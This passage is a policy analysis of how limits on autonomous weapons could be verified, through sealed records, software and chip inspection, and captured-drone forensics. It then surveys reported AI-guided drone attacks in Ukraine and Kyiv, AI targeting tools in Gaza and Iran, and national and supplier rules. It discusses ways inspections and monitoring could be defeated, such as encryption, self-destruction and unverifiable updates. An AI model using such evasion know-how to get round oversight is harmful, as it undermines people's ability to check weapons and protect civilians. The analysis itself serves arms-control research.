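Nobody appears to have tested the scheme on a weapon. Eleven years after proposing it, Altmann still listed the boxes, algorithms and communications among the things engineers had to develop.

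The scheme would also need changing to fit the September elements, because it was meant to enforce a ban. The howitzer-hunting munition in the earlier example has no operator to approve the target, so there is no approval to record. An army could instead seal a mission file before launch, listing the target type, search area, time limit and commander's name. If the munition then hit a bus, investigators could check whether the army had set the limits it claimed. They would not know whether the munition had stayed within those limits unless it had sent back data.

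### Inspecting weapons and control stations

The simplest inspection is to check whether the weapon has a way for a person to control it. Gubrud notes that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a communications link is presumably autonomous. But a weapon with a link may still be able to attack without using it. Inspectors at a control station could see what information operators receive and what they have to approve, but they might also learn how the link works, which would help an enemy jam it.

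Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only part of the weapon's software. Engineers would separate the code that releases the weapon from the rest, including navigation and sensors, and every command to that code would have to pass through one short, readable program. Inspectors would trace where a command to fire can come from. They would not need to read the rest of the software if the command can come only from a human operator, but if it can come from a part they are not allowed to see, they would have to assume that AI could give it.

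This would protect most of a weapon's secrets, but it would still give inspectors, and anyone who stole their notes, a better idea of how to attack the software. Most existing weapons would need redesigning because their parts are too closely connected to separate in this way. The proposal is therefore more realistic for the next generation of drones than for those already in service.

Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead of reading software. This would reveal less, but Mittelsteadt warns that a small drone may be able to run its AI on an ordinary processor.

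The result of each of these inspections holds only for the day it is carried out. To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved software and compare it with a hash of the weapon's software on later visits. A mismatch would show that the software had changed but not how, and armies have many legitimate reasons to update a drone. Lamberth and Scharre worry that with continuous monitoring, an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could look like a violation. They also suggest putting the essential limits into hardware that software cannot overwrite.

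Another way to detect changes is to measure the faint electromagnetic radiation that a processor emits as it runs. A sensor trained on the normal pattern could report departures from it without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers used such emissions to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Mittelsteadt, but they were not testing for autonomy in weapons. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also alter the signal, and a battlefield drone is likely to meet all three. A high detection rate would be of little use if the sensor raised a false alarm whenever one of them altered the signal.

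### Captured drones and other traces

Armies already collect and dismantle enemy drones and do not need the owner's consent, so captured drones are especially useful as evidence under a treaty without inspectors. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video from them, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the origins of drone parts.

Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated autonomously, and that the lack of an AI chip is strong evidence that a drone did not. Mittelsteadt's warning about ordinary processors makes the inference from a missing chip doubtful for small drones. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The army that captures a drone is usually at war with its owner, so other governments would want a neutral laboratory to repeat the examination.

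A weapon's behaviour can also suggest autonomy. It may react much faster than a person could, or a large swarm may adapt to events with too few operators to steer it. Drones following fixed satellite-navigation routes can show some of the same coordination without choosing any targets, so investigators would have to look for changes in behaviour during the attack.

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. It was easier to establish what the drone could do than how it had chosen its targets. Sealed records, if they had existed, could have helped to show how it chose them.

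### Limits on what others can see

Negotiators could avoid having to check software by limiting physical features. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads, because the warheads were harder to check than the missiles. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could similarly ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software chooses the targets.

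Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones in 2024, and he does not expect those countries to give them up.

Narrower limits might be more acceptable. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep the draft's operational limits. Some of these limits are much easier to check than others.

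- **Time and range.** A munition whose battery lasts 35 minutes cannot search for four hours. Examiners could establish this from a captured example, though a timer in the software would be harder to trust.
- **Type of target.** Recognition software is hard to check, but sensors are easier. A munition that can detect only radar signals, like the Israeli Harpy, cannot hunt people on foot.
- **Numbers.** Other states can roughly count the drones in a large attack, but they cannot easily tell how many of them were autonomous.
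- **Area.** Wreckage shows where a weapon came down. Investigators would also need the boundary the commander had set, which is normally secret.

The checkable versions of these limits resemble the landmine protocol's standard of eight grams of iron, because a technician can test them without asking the army what it intended. But they also apply regardless of circumstances. A short battery life limits the search even when a longer battery life would be safer for civilians, for example by giving the operator time to wait until a road is clear.

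Rules on behaviour are another possibility. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreeing on how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships. Other crews could see whether a vessel kept its distance without knowing anything about its software.

### Why controls on computing power would not help much

Much of the recent technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns large models in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections of data centres possible now, because there are no technological hurdles and existing inspection regimes offer a strong precedent. It notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an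 agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size.

These checks would reveal little about the howitzer munition. A program that recognises a few types of vehicle can be small enough to train on ordinary commercial equipment, with far less computing power than any threshold meant for the largest models, and it then runs on the munition's own processor. Checks on data centres might reveal more about decision-support software that relies on a large model, but they would not show whether an officer had properly considered its suggestions.

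Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model. Such a proof would show which program had recognised a howitzer, but not whether the camera image was genuine or whether a person had approved the strike. Proofs can also be slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a proof for a single run of Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. At that speed, a munition could complete only two proofs in a 30-minute search. Proofs for a small vision model should be much faster, and an army could produce them after the attack.

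*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that check how AI chips are used, and says engineers might adapt them for military systems, including drones. But a state could stop the checks at any moment, so the arrangement would last only while both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other stopped. The proposal also leaves open how to turn a promise about weapons into a rule that a chip can check.

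### Whether partial checks are enough

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change an inspector could count. An American government commission on AI likewise called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research into ways to verify it.

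Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest against limits on general-purpose AI. It is weaker against limits on loitering munitions, which are plainly weapons and leave wreckage. Altmann and Kallenborn also accept that nobody can reliably prove in advance that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, but unlike the sceptics, they think checks after an attack could be enough.

Whether limits on autonomy can be checked depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Mittelsteadt quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. A check that comes a year later fails this test if autonomous weapons win the war in a week. A check that late may be good enough for a rule that protects civilians during a long war, because commanders would know that investigators might later examine any of their attacks.

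Even a small random check could have some effect. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks a year and breaks the rule in 50 of them. If the treaty organisation examines 100 records chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 12 breaches the chance is about 11 per cent, roughly the threshold in the basic model. These figures assume that every attack has a record and that the record of a breach reveals it. If records are missing, checking more of the remaining ones does not make up for the gap.

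Better evidence may not settle the political argument either. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. A government that dislikes limits on autonomous weapons can always ask for more certainty than any method provides.

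### What a pilot would have to show

Altmann suggests starting with simulations and then testing real equipment with the help of governments. One of his models is the UK–Norway Initiative, in which specialists from the two countries rehearsed how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. A pilot for sealed records would have to include munitions that destroy themselves and radio links that fail, because the scheme is least developed for these conditions. An independent team would also have to count the attacks so that the organisers could check for missing records.

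The pilot would have to measure false alarms as well as detections. If 300 lawful attacks produced no false alarm, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 1 per cent. An army that made 10,000 attacks a year could still face up to 100 false alarms. Examining the full records would probably resolve many of them, but the army would have to reveal more secrets each time.

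The system's secrecy needs to be tested separately. Daley wants a technical body to measure what outsiders could learn by combining the data with other sources, and to have experts try to defeat the system without publishing their methods. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

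A government could begin proving its compliance without a treaty. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, describe how a state might do this through a detailed procedure, open data and perhaps independent observers. They apply the idea to nuclear arms and space, but an army accused of an autonomous attack could use sealed records in the same way. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes. This approach would mainly help states that had complied and wanted to prove it, and it would not need consensus in Geneva.

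Official research has concentrated on other questions. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) introduces realistic scenarios for discussing how the law applies to these weapons, which could help the designers of a pilot project choose what to simulate. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, whereas the CCW's experts have until the end of 2028 to write their instrument. It could still require armies to start keeping sealed records, leaving the question of who may open them for later.

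## AI-enabled weapons in use and the rules militaries set themselves

No army is known to have kept sealed records of its attacks in the wars of 2022 to 2026. Evidence of what AI did in those wars comes from wreckage and from soldiers, manufacturers and officials, most of whom are on one side or the other.

### Drones that lose their pilot's signal

Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones finishes an attack that a pilot has begun. The pilot flies by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can hit a moving truck even after a jammer or a hill cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until mid-2026 this was the only way either army had used machine vision at scale.

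There is good evidence that Ukraine uses AI to guide drones, partly because officials describe it openly. Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's defence AI centre, says that computer vision guides drones in the last seconds of flight when they are being jammed, and that interceptor drones use the same models against incoming Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the equipment as compact chips with built-in software that fit many kinds of drone. A workshop can therefore add the function to a drone built without it.

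The draft definition does not cover these drones, because a person has selected the target, so none of the draft duties would have changed their use. In practice, though, the pilot can be doing little more than approving a target that the software found. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in *«Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, says the pilot may not even see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square.

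Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike. If people had already picked the target, that attack would also fall outside the definition.

### Drones that choose a target

The clearest claim of an attack in which no human selected the targets has some of the weakest evidence behind it. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that ten drones had hunted and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said the drones cut their communications, searched with on-board software and attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian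 soldiers* (2026) reports that there is no video from the drones, so the claim that soldiers died rests on a later reconnaissance flight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy, as a drone maker, has a commercial interest in the story.

If it happened as he described, the definition covers it. The draft limit on types of target would have mattered most, because a weapon that attacks everything it detects has no such limit and would also attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

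Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with Tsvok's account. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until recently, also told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

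The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that the drone carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer but no antenna, and that it had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The minicomputer was not encrypted, and investigators say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing that its makers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

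New York Times reporters saw two other recovered drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The reporters did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Ukrainian officials supplied the interpretation of the code. Still, there was a technical examination with some outside checking, which is not the case for the V2U, another Russian drone. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written incident summary, relies on Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that the V2U finds and selects its own targets.

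The draft definition may not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone. Russian operators chose the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there. Russia could argue that the tanks at one named station are a "specific group of targets", which would put the attack outside the definition. Opponents could argue that the operators named only a place and left the software to find any target in it.

Existing legal duties were enough to condemn the attack, because a petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose, and people, not software, decided to send drones there.

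### Jamming over Kyiv

*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, October 2026) described long-range Russian drones that carried cameras and relayed signals to each other in a mesh network, which allowed precise strikes on Kyiv. Ukraine jammed the links. On 2 December, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that jamming was forcing the drones to select targets with on-board systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026).

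*Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, includes a source's account of what Russian drones do when jammed. Under the standard program, the drone keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, and under another it strikes anywhere. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv's Obolon district and killed at least four people.

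The definition probably covers these drones even while a pilot is flying them, because it depends on what a system can do. An army that took the draft measures on area, duration and deactivation seriously would program a jammed drone to disable itself instead of searching a city. But the measures do not limit how long a search may last, and Russia could claim that running out of fuel counts as a time limit. Striking a city indiscriminately is already unlawful.

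### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The best-documented military AI used in Gaza and Iran proposed targets to people. The Israeli army has publicised some of its use of such systems. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year there.

The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that rates people by their likely links to armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and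 described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

If both figures are right, a single officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been errors. The number of people Israel attacked because of Lavender is unknown.

Every account agrees that a person approved the strikes, so the draft definition excludes Lavender. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of autonomous weapons, cites research from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI on how software that speeds up targeting leaves operators less time to check each suggestion. In the extreme case, the operator only presses a button. The draft elements ask states to train people against automation bias, but only those who use autonomous weapons. Of the draft's duties, this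 one might have helped most in Gaza, but it would not have covered Lavender's users.

American officials have been fairly open about using AI against Iran. US Central Command said its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. In March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds while people made the final decisions on what to shoot. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets months before, so the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each one.

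On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. American newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated information about the site, which had once been part of a naval base. Nobody has shown publicly whether software passed on the old information or played any other part in the strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that reports link American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. The reports do make that link, but they do not establish that AI caused the harm.

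| Case | Who chose the target | Evidence | Covered by the draft definition? | Draft duty most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on drones, Ukraine and Russia | Pilot | Strong | No | None |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Drones | One manufacturer | Yes | Limit on target types |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the site, software the object | Wreckage, partly checked by reporters | Arguable | Military targets only, already law |
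| Kyiv, December 2026 | Probably software, after jamming | Official statements, still early | Probably | Limits on area and time, self-disabling |
| Lavender in Gaza | Software proposed, officers approved | Unnamed officers, partly denied | No | None |
| US targeting in Iran | Software proposed, officers decided | Official statements, little on single strikes | No | None |

Nobody publishes a count of military AI by type, but decision support and lock-on guidance clearly make up most of what armies use. Maven, the American targeting system, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) lists planning among Ukraine's many uses of AI, and a Ukrainian air-defence commander told Reuters (2026) that Russia increasingly used AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities. A protocol based on the draft definition would restrict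 almost none of these uses.

### National rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

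The 2023 text was apparently still in force in August 2026, when Small Wars Journal urged the Pentagon to specify when people could be removed from the decision. A month earlier, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The organisation around the directive has changed faster than its wording. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).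 None of this breaches the directive, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other state.

Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The value of that promise depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. British doctrine in 2017 used the word "autonomous" only for machines able to understand higher-level intent, which no weapon then in service could do. Since 2022 the government has instead asked for "context-appropriate human involvement", and in 2024 the defence ministry issued internal rules on approving and managing AI. These rules are broader than the Geneva draft because they cover decision support as well as weapons, but the ministry enforces them on itself.

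China's position is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five traits: lethality, no human intervention at any stage, no way to terminate the attack, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. The ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five. The howitzer munition would be exempt if it had a working recall signal or software that could not learn. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, so China would give up very little by renouncing them.

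### Declarations without the main powers

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, though Russia and China had not. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support systems, so a state that followed it would have to train its targeting officers to guard against automation bias. It is not binding and creates no body to check whether states comply.

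A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support among the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. About sixty states, including the United States but not China, supported a blueprint in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration of twenty principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

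The three texts differed, so the falling numbers do not prove that governments care less about the subject. The American reversal still matters, because the United States had promoted such voluntary measures as the alternative to a treaty. Voluntary commitments on AI lack the protection against a change of government that Amended Protocol II gave to some American limits on landmines.

### Limits written by suppliers

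AI companies have also tried to limit what armies do with their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on a right to use the models for all lawful purposes. It said that it had no plans for the two excluded uses but that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic refused, saying that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people.

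On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The attack on Iran began the next day, and American newspapers reported that Central Command still used Claude in the attack, through Maven. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

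OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order and said it kept similar limits. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is part of that policy, so the contract's limit could change if the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 had a similar result, because other companies, notably Palantir, took over the work. Supplier limits do make things harder for a military, and the Pentagon's reaction suggests that it took this one seriously. But they restrain an army only if no rival company will accept the contract. They work even less well for cheap hardware. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but resellers elsewhere stock it for a few hundred dollars, and it has turned up in several Russian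 weapons.

### Military value

The rifle lasers that the Pentagon cancelled in 1995 would have cost about $110,000 each. The computer that guides some Russian drones costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN compare it with the older image-matching unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, which has a 25-megahertz processor and weighs about 20 kilograms. The drone computer does the same job on a board the size of a credit card, and manufacturers can move it from one drone to another.

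Drone production is closer in scale to that of landmines than to that of any laser weapon. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026). President Zelenskyy said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). That figure is a wartime intelligence claim, but even half of it would far exceed spending on the laser programme.

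Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at about 95 per cent. This shows the value of drones more than that of autonomy, since people pilot most of them. Autonomy mainly adds resistance to jamming, but it also protects pilots, whom both armies target.

Armies have other ways to beat jamming. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable stays under its pilot's control because jammers cannot block its signal, but the cable limits its range. Mesh networks reach much further, and they kept people in control of some attacks on Kyiv until Ukraine learned to disrupt the networks. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that, for moving targets deep behind the front, the only alternative to autonomy is a communications system such as Starlink or a complicated chain of relays. Russia lacks secure access to a system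 like Starlink.

According to the same study, using large numbers of drones would make up for recognition software that was wrong a quarter of the time. That may be true for the attacker, but people on the ground would face about 250 misdirected attacks from 1,000 such drones.

On this evidence, autonomous guidance resembles mines in 1980 much more than blinding lasers in 1995, because it is cheap, armies already use it, and its simpler forms are widespread. Full target selection is still in trials and early use, so it is the part armies could most easily give up, though the attacks on Kyiv suggest this may not be true for long.

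### What battlefield observation cannot establish

The presence of an AI-capable processor in a drone does not show whether a person or software chose the target. In June 2025 Beskrestnov, also known as Flash, published photographs of a Shahed with a Jetson Orin processor. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reports that the drone also had a radio modem that let operators steer it from up to 150 kilometres away.

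A missing antenna is better evidence that nobody was flying the drone remotely, but a drone that navigates to fixed coordinates using images of the ground may not need an antenna either. In Zaporizhzhia the code was the deciding evidence, and investigators could read it only because Russia had not encrypted the computer, a mistake it could easily correct.

The evidence is also one-sided. Ukrainian officials examine Russian drones, show them to foreign reporters and have good reason to stress how indiscriminate they are. Several of the main reports trace back to Beskrestnov alone. Russian examiners hold most of the wreckage of Ukrainian drones, and few outsiders would trust what they published. The public record may therefore understate Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons.

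Decision-support systems usually leave no physical evidence of how they were used. A bomb leaves the same crater whether an officer studied the target for two days or approved a name on a list after 20 seconds. Only records from inside the headquarters, or testimony from people who worked there, as with Lavender, could show which happened.

A drone strike can remain unexplained even when many people witness it. When a drone hit the shopping centre in Obolon, a pilot could have chosen the target, software could have selected it after jamming cut the link, or the drone could have gone off course.
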